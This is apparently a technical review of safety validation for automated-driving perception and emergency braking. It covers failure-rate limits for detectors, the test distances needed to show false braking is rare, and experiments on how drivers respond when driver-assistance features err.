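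Engineers who had not developed the network tested it on about 209,000 new images. The table compares the main requirements with the results.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
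| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% or 3% (see below) | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK with the check meets all the requirements, but the last row does not support this. Their specification allows at most 1 per cent of five-frame sequences to have a pedestrian missed in more than one frame, but their table of results allows 3 per cent. Under the 1 per cent limit, neither version meets all the requirements, because the detector alone produces too many false detections and the version with the check has too many runs of misses.

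The check for unfamiliar inputs also added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres of the car. Of these, 2,546 involved the only adult man in the test images, a construction worker. The training images had shown two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. The check therefore rejected a person in unfamiliar clothing, even though construction workers are likely to be on the road.

These misses are more dangerous than the rate of 3.2 per cent suggests. If the check wrongly rejects a pedestrian even once before braking starts, SMIRK ignores that pedestrian for the rest of the encounter, unlike in the stopped-car example, where a single missed frame does not have this effect. The safety case does not give the share of pedestrians whom the check rejects at least once, which is the figure needed to judge the danger.

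The tests of the complete system did not expose the problem. The team chose 25 scenarios with pedestrians from 2,430 combinations, so that every pair of values, such as a child and a fast car, occurred at least once. SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all 25 and prevented 23 collisions. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. Four scenarios featured the construction worker, and SMIRK braked for him each time. It ignored simple shapes in all 13 scenarios that contained them. Repeats with slightly altered values gave equally good results. With so few scenarios, the tests can easily miss a fault that affects a few pedestrians in a hundred.

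Several parts of the argument remain unproved. The team adapted the limits from earlier work, including an example in the AMLAS guidance, without calculating how many missed frames would lead to a collision. The results on false alarms depend on spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, which the team used to represent everything that is not a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues' first lesson is that simulated images are particularly weak as examples of what the system should ignore. No test used a real camera or included rain, darkness or a second person.

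False detections are also hard to interpret. The team counted a detection as false if the network's box around a pedestrian overlapped too little with the correct one. Most of the false detections that remained after the check were of distant children with badly placed boxes, and braking for them would have been right. A requirement on the network's output can therefore be stricter than necessary for safety in one respect and too lax in another.

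Later work has filled some of these gaps. ISO 21448 was still a draft when the team began, and ISO has since published it along with ISO/PAS 8800. Neither sets a limit on missed frames, but MoSAFE, published a year after SMIRK, offers a way to derive one from the car's braking. Borg and colleagues planned to add search methods to their tests. Other researchers had already used a genetic algorithm to find dangerous scenarios for PeVi, the pedestrian detection system that Borg and colleagues used as the model for SMIRK. A similar search might have found the construction worker.

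### Real software or a provable model

A simulator can run the software that will go into the car, so it can show behaviour that nobody thought to model, such as the gentle acceleration of WISE-ADS. The equations would never have shown this because they contained a different assumption. A simulation can also handle traffic too complicated for the equations.

Simulation cannot cover every sequence of detections and misses. In an approach of 56 frames, the detector can find or miss the vehicle in each frame, so there are about 72 quadrillion possible sequences. The 500 runs on WISE-ADS took 54 seconds each, and at that rate one run of every sequence would take over 100 billion years. Even if the tester considered only sequences with a single unbroken streak of misses, there would be 1,596 combinations of starting point and length, and simulating each one 100 times would take about 100 days.

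Czarnecki and Kuwajima needed only 7.5 hours because they used the model to choose which moment and which lengths to test. The model also covers every sequence at once, and the same equations apply to other speeds, gaps and braking forces. A carmaker can therefore give a supplier a fixed limit on missed frames, and the supplier can test against it without the rest of the car. Statistical tests then have to show that the detector stays within that limit.

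However, the guarantee applies only to the equations. If the real tracker takes longer to recover a lost vehicle than the model assumes, or the road is more slippery, the calculated limit may be too high, and the calculation will not reveal the error. A simulator can reveal the tracker's delay because it runs the real tracker, but it can reveal the effect of a slippery road only if it is set to simulate one. If the model and the simulator share an assumption, their agreement is therefore not evidence that the assumption is correct.

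Czarnecki and Kuwajima recommend using each method to check the assumptions of the one before it. They suggest using simulation to check the equations, closed tracks to check the simulator, and public roads to find situations that nobody has listed. Where the software is too complex for an exact derivation, they suggest estimating the dangerous error patterns from many simulated runs.

If the WISE-ADS engineers can build a detector that almost never misses the stopped vehicle in more than 16 frames, they can rely on the calculation and use the simulator only to confirm that the calculation's assumptions err on the safe side. If they need to allow for 23 missed frames, the calculation doesn't cover the additional seven, and they have to justify those with tests on every kind of road and approach that the car will meet.

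## Setting limits on failure rates and showing they are met

For the simulated car running WISE-ADS, missing 24 or more frames in a 56-frame approach can cause a crash. No detector can rule this out completely, so engineers have to decide how rare it must be. They start with a crash rate they would accept for the whole car and divide it among the components, so that each has its own limit. They then have to show that each component stays within its limit, which takes a very large amount of data when the failure is very rare.

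### Choosing an acceptable rate

ISO 21448 lists several principles for choosing an acceptance criterion. Under GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", a new system must carry no more risk than comparable systems already in use. A positive risk balance requires the feature to prevent more harm than it causes. Under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), the manufacturer must keep reducing the risk as long as further measures are reasonable. The minimum endogenous mortality principle compares the added risk with the lowest natural death rate of any age group.

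The principles need different data, as Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. A positive risk balance requires an estimate of the crashes that the feature will prevent, while ALARP requires a study of which improvements are feasible. The principles can also lead to different decisions. An AEB system that prevents 1,000 crashes and causes 100 has a positive balance, but under ALARP the manufacturer would still have to make a cheap change that avoids 50 of those 100. The balance also does not show who bears the risk. The people hurt by false braking are often in the car behind and may gain nothing from the system.

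The resulting criterion is often a number. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a limit of one undesired event per million kilometres. Engineers then translate this criterion into a validation target, the result that a particular test has to produce.

### From a crash rate to missed frames

Safety cases often fail to connect claims about the car's safety to claims about its detector's accuracy. *The missing link* gives the example of an earlier template, which includes sample claims that the car averages at most 89 crashes per million miles and that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87 per cent of the images that contain them. The template has no argument connecting the second figure to the first.

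Czarnecki and Kuwajima fill this gap with a safety case that leads from the crash rate to the error pattern. For each situation, such as approaching a stopped vehicle, they split the crash rate into three factors:

crash rate = (crashes per hazardous behaviour) × (hazardous behaviours per approach) × (approaches per kilometre)

Engineers can estimate the last factor from recorded traffic. The first is hard to determine, so Czarnecki and Kuwajima set it to 1, which treats every hazardous braking interruption as a crash. This is conservative, since many of these interruptions are harmless. That leaves the middle factor, which engineers have to limit and divide among the parts of the car.

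Czarnecki and Kuwajima leave the limits open. Suppose a manufacturer accepts one crash per 10 million kilometres and its cars approach a stopped vehicle once every 10 kilometres. One branch of the safety case could then look like this:

| Level | Decision | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Whole car | Accept one crash per 10 million km | 10⁻⁷ per km |
| Situation | Allow a tenth of this for approaches to a stopped vehicle | 10⁻⁸ per km |
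| Hazardous behaviour | Convert to braking interruptions per approach | 10⁻⁷ per approach |
| Vehicle system | Give half to the driving system, the rest to the brakes, power train and electrical supply | 5 × 10⁻⁸ per approach |
| Component | Give half of the driving system's share to the detector | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per approach |
| Error pattern | Limit 24 or more missed frames in 56 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per approach |

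The detector may therefore produce the dangerous pattern in at most one of every 40 million approaches. Engineers can divide this limit further among the conditions that affect what the sensor records. If 5 per cent of approaches happen in heavy rain, the detector could have a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ in heavy rain and 10⁻⁸ otherwise, because the weighted total is just under the limit of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸.

At the top level, the manufacturer must also reserve part of the permitted crash rate for situations nobody has listed. Adding up the shares works only if failures in different systems rarely coincide. If the design relies on a radar to detect what the camera misses, engineers must model how often both miss the same object. Czarnecki and Kuwajima wrote the template for a car without a supervising driver and for crashes of any severity. A manufacturer that accepts more minor crashes than fatal ones would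 repeat the division for each severity class.

### Why an average miss rate misleads

Developers usually report the share of objects that a detector misses over a large set of images. Suppose this share is 10 per cent. If misses in different frames were independent, the chance of 24 or more misses during an approach of 56 frames would be about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the detector instead missed 10 per cent of vehicles in every frame and detected the rest in every frame, the average miss rate would be the same, but the chance would be 0.1.

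Real detectors lie between these cases. Consecutive frames show the same vehicle in the same light from almost the same position, so a detector that misses the vehicle in one frame will probably miss it in the next. A simple model of how quickly the danger grows divides the approach into blocks of equal length and gives the detector a 10 per cent chance of missing the vehicle for the whole of each block.

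| How misses occur | Chance of 24 or more misses in 56 frames |
|---|---|
| Each frame independently | 0.00000000017 |
| In blocks of 2 frames | 0.0000065 |
| In blocks of 4 frames | 0.0015 |
| In blocks of 8 frames | 0.026 |
| Throughout the approach or not at all | 0.1 |

If a detector's misses were independent from frame to frame, it could miss one frame in eight and still meet the limit of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. If it instead missed each vehicle either in every frame or in none, it could miss only one vehicle in 40 million. Engineers therefore cannot tell from an average miss rate whether a detector meets the limit unless they also know how the misses cluster.

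*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports the same effect in simulations of a car following another vehicle. Collisions fell as the car detected the vehicle ahead in more frames, but only up to about 75 per cent of frames. The length of the gaps between detections had a much stronger influence.

In its last step, *The missing link* derives the rate of a dangerous pattern from single-frame error rates. This is convenient because developers already measure those rates, but the derivation has to include how a miss in one frame affects the chance of a miss in the next. A more direct method is to run the detector on recordings of complete approaches and count the approaches in which the pattern occurs.

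### How far to drive without false braking

ISO 21448 contains a worked example of setting a limit on false braking by an AEB system, which Betschinske and colleagues use as the baseline for their study. In the example, AEB must not brake falsely more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Engineers calculate the human rate by dividing the yearly number of rear-end collisions by the distance that all vehicles travel in a year. ISO suggests a low estimate for the collisions and a high one for the distance, which makes the limit stricter. Engineers can also add a safety factor.

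The next step is to find how far test cars must drive to show that the system meets this limit. If false braking occurs at random with an average rate *r* per kilometre, the probability of driving a distance *d* without any is e^(−*rd*). For 95 per cent confidence, a system that only just exceeds the limit must have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing:

e^(−*rd*) = 0.05, which gives *d* = −ln(0.05)/*r* ≈ 3/*r*

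If drivers cause one rear-end collision every 2 million kilometres, the test cars have to cover 6 million kilometres without false braking for 95 per cent confidence. A hundred cars driving 500 kilometres a day each would need 120 days. ISO's example uses 67 per cent confidence, which reduces the distance to 2.2 million kilometres, while 99 per cent would require 9.2 million. Betschinske and colleagues say the distance grows by a factor of 4.6 between 67 and 99 per cent, but the formula gives 4.2.

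The system fails the test if it brakes falsely even once. The engineers cannot then extend the test until the average rate looks better, because each extension gives an inadequate system another chance to pass. They could decide before the test to allow one event, but the required distance would then rise to about 4.7/*r*. A test that allows no events also often fails good systems. A system that brakes falsely at half the permitted rate has only a 22 per cent chance of passing, and even one at a tenth of the permitted rate has only a 74 per cent chance.

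The benchmark is conservative because it compares false braking with collisions, although most false braking does not cause one. It is also too lenient in one respect, because it overstates the benefit of AEB. Betschinske and colleagues interpret the example as a positive risk balance, in which AEB must not cause more rear-end collisions than it could prevent, but AEB cannot prevent all the collisions in the statistics. The net effect depends on how often false braking leads to a crash.

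The formula also assumes that events are independent and that the test routes resemble normal driving. But false braking may occur repeatedly at one bridge or road sign, and a fleet that never passes that place will not find the problem, however far it drives.

Someone also has to decide whether each braking event was false. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) warns that test engineers often rely on their own judgement, which can bias the count. This bias matters a great deal when a single event determines the test result.

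By the same formula, engineers would need 120 million approaches without the dangerous pattern to confirm the safety case's detector limit of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per approach. With one approach every 10 kilometres, that is 1.2 billion kilometres, 40 times the distance needed to test the crash rate of the whole car. Dividing a crash rate makes each share smaller and therefore harder to confirm. However, engineers can record approaches without driving the kilometres between them.

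### Proposals for reducing the distance

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to shorten the road test. One is to accept a lower confidence level, which leaves more doubt about the result. The table summarises the other nine.

| Proposal | Why it could save driving | Main assumption or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Allow for false braking that does no harm | The permitted rate of false braking rises | Engineers know how often false braking leads to a crash |
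| Count false collision predictions | They occur more often than false braking | The share that leads to braking is known for the new system |
| Test redundant channels separately | Each channel may fail more often | The channels have no weakness in common |
| Evaluate results as they arrive | Engineers can stop early or continue after an event | Both hypotheses are at least as strict as the criterion |
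| Use Bayesian statistics | Knowledge from earlier systems counts as evidence | The earlier systems behave like the new one |
| Choose demanding routes | More errors occur per kilometre | Engineers can convert the result to normal driving |
| Extrapolate from near misses | Near misses are more common than the event itself | The chosen measure of closeness fits the statistical model |
| Replay old recordings | The software needs no new drives | The recordings match what the new sensors would record |
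| Test selected scenarios | Rare situations can occur on demand | The scenarios cover real traffic well enough |

The first proposal drops the cautious assumption in ISO's benchmark that every false braking event leads to a collision. Suppose a vehicle follows closely in one in five such events, and its driver fails to stop in one in ten of those cases. One event in 50 then leads to a collision, so the test distance falls from 6 million to 120,000 kilometres. This distance depends on both estimates. If three in ten drivers fail to stop, the test needs to be three times as long.

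Engineers can also estimate how often an AEB system brakes falsely by counting its false collision predictions. Some of these may not lead to braking, for example because the prediction disappears before the system acts. If one false prediction in 100 leads to braking, engineers can test for a rate 100 times as high, but they also need data to measure that share. Recordings from older cars could supply the data if the new system produces similar false predictions on them, but no method yet exists for correcting the estimate if it does not.

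Some statistical methods reduce the required test distance through assumptions instead of evidence. In Bayesian statistics, engineers begin with a distribution that describes what they believe about the failure rate before the test. With a common choice called Jeffreys' prior, the required distance falls from 3/*r* to about 1.9/*r* without any new evidence about the car. Betschinske and colleagues recommend a neutral starting distribution until there is an accepted way to include earlier knowledge. They also found that sequential testing, which evaluates results as they arrive, needs less distance than the standard minimum at 99 per cent confidence only if engineers accept more than about a 92 per cent chance of rejecting a good system. Its practical benefit is that engineers do not have to start again after a single false braking event.

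Extrapolating from near misses looks more promising. Betschinske and colleagues cite studies that used it to estimate collision rates from much less driving. The results were consistent with traffic statistics, although the estimates varied with the measure of closeness. Replaying recordings is already common when only the software changes, but a new camera or mounting position can change what the detector receives, so the old recordings may no longer apply.

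They conclude that none of these methods is broadly accepted or can fully replace road driving. This cautious conclusion is more credible because Continental, the supplier that funded the research and employs some of the researchers, would benefit from shorter tests. The problem is greater at higher levels of automation, where the same calculation gives test distances that no manufacturer could drive. A draft ISO specification suggests that Level 3 systems need about as much road testing as Level 2 systems, but that amount does not follow from the calculation.

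### Missed braking against false braking

Lowering the threshold at which AEB brakes, like lowering a detector's confidence threshold, reduces misses but increases false braking. Errors in position and speed can cause both misses and false braking. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) groups errors that make a dangerous situation look safe with missed detections, and errors that make a safe situation look dangerous with false ones.

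*Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) shows the effect of a very sensitive setting in a system that uses a camera to check obstacles located by radar. The system braked in all 33 staged emergencies, but also in all three staged sessions without a threat and in 29 of 33 unstaged sessions. Reviewers found a real obstacle in the car's path in each of those 29 sessions, but few drivers would expect emergency braking so often. A higher threshold would reduce false braking, but the system would miss some obstacles. Braking in all 33 emergencies is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to 9 per cent.

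False braking is a large problem because real emergencies are rare. In the simulations by Pan and colleagues, the monitor gave 26,276 justified brake commands for crossing targets and 799 needless ones, a ratio of 33 to 1. But a third of the relevant simulated encounters were avoidable collisions. If the share on the road were one in 10,000 and the error rates stayed the same, the monitor would brake needlessly about 150 times for every justified command. The true ratio would probably be better, because harmless encounters on real roads would mostly be less close than the simulated ones. Even so, a false-braking rate of about 1 per cent per encounter that is acceptable in a test can be intolerable in traffic.

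Needless braking can cause a rear-end crash, and drivers complain about it. Designers therefore often accept some missed emergencies if the driver can still respond or, in the case of Pan and colleagues' monitor, if the main driving system can. They can accept fewer missed emergencies in a driverless car without such a backup.

Better information can lower both error rates at once. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned AEB system at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. The system calculates a risk score between 0 and 1 from the positions and movements of nearby road users over the last 60 frames. People had labelled only a small part of the training data, mostly dangerous events, so a second network labelled the rest. Almost all of the remaining data showed normal driving, so wrong labels there could teach the system to brake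 for no reason. The developers used a check based on the laws of motion to filter out implausible labels. They also moved ambiguous examples out of the labelled set, because people disagreed about when the car should brake.

Li Auto put the system into hundreds of thousands of cars. Over a billion kilometres, it made more than 100 justified interventions for each false one, and the distance driven without an accident was 35 per cent longer than with a system that used only rules. This is strong evidence that a learned system can keep false braking rare relative to justified braking. However, it does not show how often false braking occurs per kilometre, because that also depends on how often the cars braked correctly. If they did so once every 100,000 kilometres, they braked falsely at most once every 10 million, but false braking could be ten times as frequent if correct braking was too.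 Most of the distance driven came from cars already on the road, so a manufacturer could not use such evidence to justify the first release.

### Whether a target holds in rain and at a distance

A detector may meet its failure limit in the recordings used to adjust it but exceed that limit in other recordings. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested this with a lidar detector made up of four neural networks. It rejects a detection when the networks' estimates of the object's position differ too much or their confidence that the object exists is too low. The performance target limits the average share of wrong detections among those that remain in a frame.

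The researchers chose a rejection threshold in one condition and used it unchanged in another. They compared near with far objects, clear weather with rain, and two public driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. For each change, a statistical test had three possible outcomes: the detector's failure rate met the target, it exceeded the target, or the data were inconclusive.

When every frame was counted as independent, 168 of 240 tests gave a clear result. At a limit of 10 per cent wrong detections, thresholds chosen for near objects or clear weather often failed for far objects or rain. At a limit of 1 per cent, the clearest failure came from moving a threshold between the two datasets, which also meant changing to a separately trained detector.

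But frames from one recording are not independent. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, only 5 of the 240 tests gave a clear result. Showing that a detector meets the 1 per cent limit requires at least 299 independent recordings to choose the threshold and 368 more to test it, all without a wrong detection. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings, 24 of them in daytime rain. The study therefore gives reason to doubt that a target carries over, but does not prove that the target fails in rain.

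A common measure of detector quality would not have revealed the problem in rain. The measure, which shows how well the uncertainty score separates correct from wrong detections, rose slightly from 0.844 to 0.856, even though the share of wrong detections before filtering rose from 33 to 42 per cent.

The thresholds that met the 1 per cent limit after a change of condition rejected at least 71 per cent of the correct detections. In a car, the driving policy would never receive these detections of real vehicles. A detector can therefore meet a target for false detections alone by ignoring real vehicles, so Patel and Jung call for a second target on missed objects. Their exact figures are specific to these detectors, one of which found only 40 per cent of the marked cars in nuScenes after shortened training.

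### Whether engineers must identify triggering conditions

ISO 21448 requires engineers to identify the triggering conditions that can lead to hazardous behaviour and to evaluate how the system responds. Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that identifying these conditions may be impossible for a neural network and is not necessary for safety. A detector may miss a car because of something in the background or a pattern of noise that nobody can describe. To prove the cause, engineers would need a second image that differs only in that respect, which they often cannot produce.

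Czarnecki and Kuwajima would instead group the approaches by vehicle type, road layout, weather and similar conditions, and measure how often the dangerous error pattern occurs in each group. They would consider the detector good enough if the weighted total of these rates is below the limit, whatever caused the individual misses. They would still use known triggering conditions to choose the groups and the test data, and they acknowledge that knowing a cause can help engineers correct the weakness and strengthen the safety case.

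Patel and Jung stay closer to the standard. They argue that a target met in one condition must be tested again under a triggering condition before it counts as evidence there. They do not prove that rain or distance causes hazardous behaviour, but they treat both as potential triggering conditions and measure the errors in each, much as Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose. The two positions therefore differ less over how to test known conditions than over how to handle unidentified ones.

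A miss rate measured in a test is valid on the road only if the mix of pedestrians within each group is the same in both. SMIRK's construction worker illustrates this. Suppose one in 100 adults in a daylight test wears work clothes, and the system misses all of them but nobody else. The miss rate for adults in daylight is then 1 per cent, but near roadworks it would be 50 per cent if half of the adults there wore such clothes.

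Smaller groups reduce this problem, but each one needs its own data. If every group has to meet the same limit separately, ten times as many groups require about ten times as many recordings. Czarnecki and Kuwajima are right that engineers can limit how often misses occur without explaining every miss. But engineers still have to search for triggering conditions to know which groups to measure separately.

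## How drivers respond when the feature errs

Integrity levels and test distances both depend on the share of people who can prevent a crash once the feature errs. Analysts usually estimate this share, but experiments with drivers can measure it.

### The driver of a car that brakes for nothing

In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023) tested 32 people aged 24 to 46 in a driving simulator. On a country road, a Level 2 feature steered the car and held its speed at up to 100 km/h. When a vehicle ahead moved into a left-turn lane and slowed, the automatic emergency braking system wrongly treated it as an obstacle, gave a warning and braked at 5 m/s². Meanwhile, a truck was following, visible in the mirror. The driver could cancel the braking only by pressing the accelerator.

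Seven of the 32 participants pressed the accelerator to override the automatic braking before the car stopped. Nine put a foot on the accelerator but never pressed it, nine didn't move their foot at all, and seven pressed the brake. Half of the participants had experience with such systems and had read instructions, adapted from Volkswagen and Tesla manuals, on how to override the braking. They did no better than the others, and six of the nine who didn't move their foot were in this group.

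The seven successful drivers took an average of 0.82 seconds to start moving their foot and another 1.09 seconds to press the pedal. A car braking at 5 m/s² loses 34 km/h in that time, so the truck driver behind has a much slower car ahead even when the car's driver responds correctly.

A hazard that only 22 per cent of drivers can avert belongs in C3. But controllability also includes what other road users can do to avoid harm, so the rating for false braking depends largely on the driver behind. A false warning without braking seems much less dangerous. In another simulator study, *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions*, more than two thirds of drivers responded to a false warning by lifting off the accelerator, and only about 6 per cent braked.

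### The driver behind

The following driver's chances of avoiding a collision depend on how long the needless braking lasts. Drivers take about 0.7 seconds to start braking when they expect to brake and 1.0 to 1.5 seconds when they are surprised, according to a German review of 160 sources cited by Paula and colleagues. If the car ahead brakes at 5 m/s² for half a second, the gap shrinks by about 3 metres before a driver with a 1.5-second reaction time responds. If the car ahead instead brakes to a stop from 60 km/h and the same driver then brakes equally hard, that driver needs a gap of at least 25 metres.

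In a TU Darmstadt dissertation, *Objektive Bewertung der Kontrollierbarkeit nicht situationsgerechter Reaktionen umfeldsensorbasierter Fahrerassistenzsysteme*, Weitzel (2013) measured how drivers on an airfield responded when a vehicle ahead braked. Participants, who did not know the purpose of the test, followed a car towing a dummy vehicle at 60 to 65 km/h. The dummy then braked partially, fully or in stages. In a fourth series, the drivers were reading a text in the passenger footwell when it braked. The apparatus ended each trial before contact, and Weitzel calculated how close the vehicles would have come.

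| Test | Drivers | Upper limit on share unable to avoid contact | Earlier estimate from simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial braking | 12 | 3% | 10% |
| Full braking | 12 | 23% | 10% |
| Staged braking | 14 | 1% | 1% |
| Partial braking, distracted driver | 14 | 18% | 50% |

Reaction times did not differ significantly between the three series without distraction, but distracted drivers reacted much later. The simulation overestimated the harm from distraction, partly because it did not account for the benefit of light early braking.

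The limits of 1 and 3 per cent are uncertain. Counting alone, twelve successes in twelve trials would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 22 per cent. Weitzel obtained smaller limits by fitting a normal distribution to the closest distances and calculating how much of it lay below zero. This method uses more of the data, but twelve drivers are too few to show whether the distribution fits at the extreme end, where crashes occur. The closest distances under partial and full braking also did not differ significantly, so much of the difference between 3 and 23 per cent may be due to chance.

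It is also hard to keep test drivers from expecting the hazard. Some of Weitzel's participants had already encountered a braking vehicle in other trials, so the experimenters gave them uneventful drives first and told them that no hazard would follow. Universität der Bundeswehr München's *ADAS Automatic Emergency Brake System* describes another approach, in which drivers pass a roadside structure several times before a cube flies out of it.

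Drivers' own reports are a poor substitute for measurements of how hard they brake. Many of Weitzel's participants reported braking lightly, although every measured peak deceleration in the partial-braking series exceeded 5 m/s². The car's brake assistant may have produced some of that deceleration.

### What twenty successes can establish

A code of practice from the European research project PReVENT, published in 2009, recommends at least 20 valid trials to support a rating of C2, all of them successful. The arithmetic is the same as for a test drive without false braking. If a share *p* of drivers can control the situation, the chance that *n* drivers in a row will do so is *p*ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the number of drivers needed for 95 per cent confidence:

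*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(*p*)

If all 20 drivers in a test succeed, the result shows that at least 86 per cent of drivers can cope, which the code rounds to 85. Almost one driver in seven could therefore still fail to control the hazard, although C2 allows at most one in ten. Weitzel calls the 85 per cent figure a concession to the effort of testing. Showing 90 per cent requires 29 drivers without a failure, and showing the 99 per cent needed for C1 requires 299. If one driver fails, the numbers rise to 46 and 473. In practice, experts usually decide between C1 and C2 by judgement.

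A small test can still rule out a gross problem. If a fifth of drivers could not control the situation, the chance that all 20 drivers in a test would control it is about 1 per cent. Larger tests also reject many hazards that should pass. When 97 per cent of drivers can control the situation, a 29-person test that allows no failures has only a 41 per cent chance of success.

The result applies only to drivers and situations like those in the test. Paula and colleagues excluded people over 55, who react more slowly. Their participants were 29 on average, so the study probably shows a best case for how drivers respond.

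### When the car does not brake

Weitzel tested only needless braking, reasoning that a car whose AEB fails to act behaves like a car without AEB. This holds if the driver does not rely on the system. Weitzel notes that it must be shown to hold for continuous support such as adaptive cruise control.

Paula and colleagues cite an experiment by M. S. Young and colleagues in which drivers using adaptive cruise control and lane centring braked 1.0 to 1.5 seconds later than in manual driving when the system did not respond to a braking vehicle ahead. Paula and colleagues also cite a study which found that drivers who knew the system's limits and had experience with it could react about as quickly as in manual driving.

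The delay from relying on the system is large compared with the margin in the stopped-car calculation. A surprised driver needs 1.0 to 1.5 seconds to brake, and reliance on the system doubles this to 2 to 3 seconds. An interruption of 1.97 seconds at the worst moment is enough for contact, and one of 3 seconds can cause an impact in class S2. Without the added delay, the driver could avoid contact by braking as hard as the car would have.

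For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected road recordings of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 vehicle models. The cars ran openpilot, driver-assistance software that can control a car itself or log what the factory system does. After excluding turns, lane changes and stops at junctions, they analysed 6,206 takeovers.

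When drivers braked or steered, they began before the feature switched off in 65.6 per cent of cases, typically by less than a tenth of a second. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead when the feature switched off. Wang and Zhou found that in 78.5 per cent of these cases, the lowest time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. In takeovers with braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the feature switched off.

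The four drivers in five may still have responded adequately, because the time to collision can keep falling at first even when a driver is braking hard enough to avoid contact. Suppose a car is 40 metres behind another and closing at 10 m/s. Braking 1.25 m/s² harder than the vehicle ahead is enough to avoid contact, but the time to collision falls at first unless the difference exceeds 2.5 m/s². Wang and Zhou estimate that half of the conflicts ended within 2.1 seconds and about three quarters within five.

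They also reviewed 749 takeovers that their screening had marked as safety-critical.

| Situation | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid closing on a vehicle ahead | 323 | 43.1% |
| Of these, vehicle missing, late or inconsistent in the logged signals | 97 | 13.0% |
| Sudden cut-in | 82 | 10.9% |

In 40 per cent of the rapid-closing cases, the time to collision fell below two seconds after the driver took over, and 17 per cent of drivers braked harder than 5 m/s². The 97 cases with faulty signals resemble the missed detections in the stopped-car example. But the recordings do not include the factory systems' internal data, so they cannot show whether a sensor, a tracker or something else was at fault.

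Drivers seem to step in when the car brakes later than they would. Wang and Zhou fitted a model of human braking to 822 takeovers and used it to simulate what a driver would have done in the second before each moment of assisted driving. A takeover became more likely as the car's closing speed, relative to the gap to the vehicle ahead, increased compared with the simulated driver's. Adding this comparison to a statistical model improved its predictions only slightly, from 0.756 to 0.765 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

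A collection of takeovers cannot show how often drivers failed to take over when they should have. Many of the recordings also came from volunteers who had installed openpilot and may supervise a car differently from other owners.

### Drivers choose higher speeds

A driver can also reduce the safety margin when the feature is working correctly. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, lent 40 Boston-area drivers a car with adaptive cruise control for about four weeks. One of the two models could also keep itself centred in the lane. Monfort, Reagan and colleagues (2022) report in *Speeding behavior while using adaptive cruise control and lane centering* that the likelihood of speeding was 95 per cent with adaptive cruise control and 77 per cent in manual driving. The figure of "24 percent more likely" in IIHS's *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers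 to speed* (2021) comes from this comparison.

The effect on speed was small. It was largest on roads with a 55 mph limit, where speeders averaged about 8 mph over the limit and the feature added a little more than 1 mph. Using a common formula, IIHS calculates that this raises the risk of a fatal crash by about 10 per cent. The study analysed no crashes, and the calculation excludes the feature's other effects, such as longer following distances and earlier braking, which could offset some or all of the increase.

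Gershon, Noonan and Lenneman (2025) found a similar pattern in *The Impact of Electrification and Partial Automation on Driver Speeding Behavior*, which followed 24 drivers of Tesla and Cadillac cars for a month each, over about 38,000 miles. On motorways and similar roads, periods of speeding lasted almost three times as long with partial automation as without it. Some of this difference is expected, because a car set above the limit stays there, while a human driver's speed varies. In both studies, drivers chose when to switch the feature on, and may have used it on trips when they meant to drive fast anyway. IIHS reduced this problem by comparing only driving in free-flowing traffic.

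For a hazard analysis, the vehicle's total speed matters more than any increase the feature causes. Stopping from 63 mph takes 31 per cent more distance than stopping from 55 mph, and an additional 1 mph adds about 3 per cent more. An analyst who assumes that drivers obey the limit will therefore specify too short a detection range, even if the feature does not change their behaviour.

### Whether one rating can last

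How drivers adapt to a feature depends on the kind of error it makes. One Tesla owner interviewed for *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024) almost always keeps a foot on the accelerator, ready to override sudden braking. This driver would probably have outperformed most of the simulator participants. But the same habit keeps the driver's foot off the brake if the car fails to detect an obstacle, and could cancel justified emergency braking.

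Drivers' attention tends to decline with use. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues found in 2021 that Volvo drivers using lane centring were more likely than manual drivers to take their eyes or hands off the driving task in the second part of a four-week trial (cited in their 2025 paper, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*). Attention can also decline within minutes. In a separate test of steering errors, Paula and colleagues' participants drove 8.7 kilometres without a fault, and 29 of 31 then had their hands off the wheel when the car left its lane.

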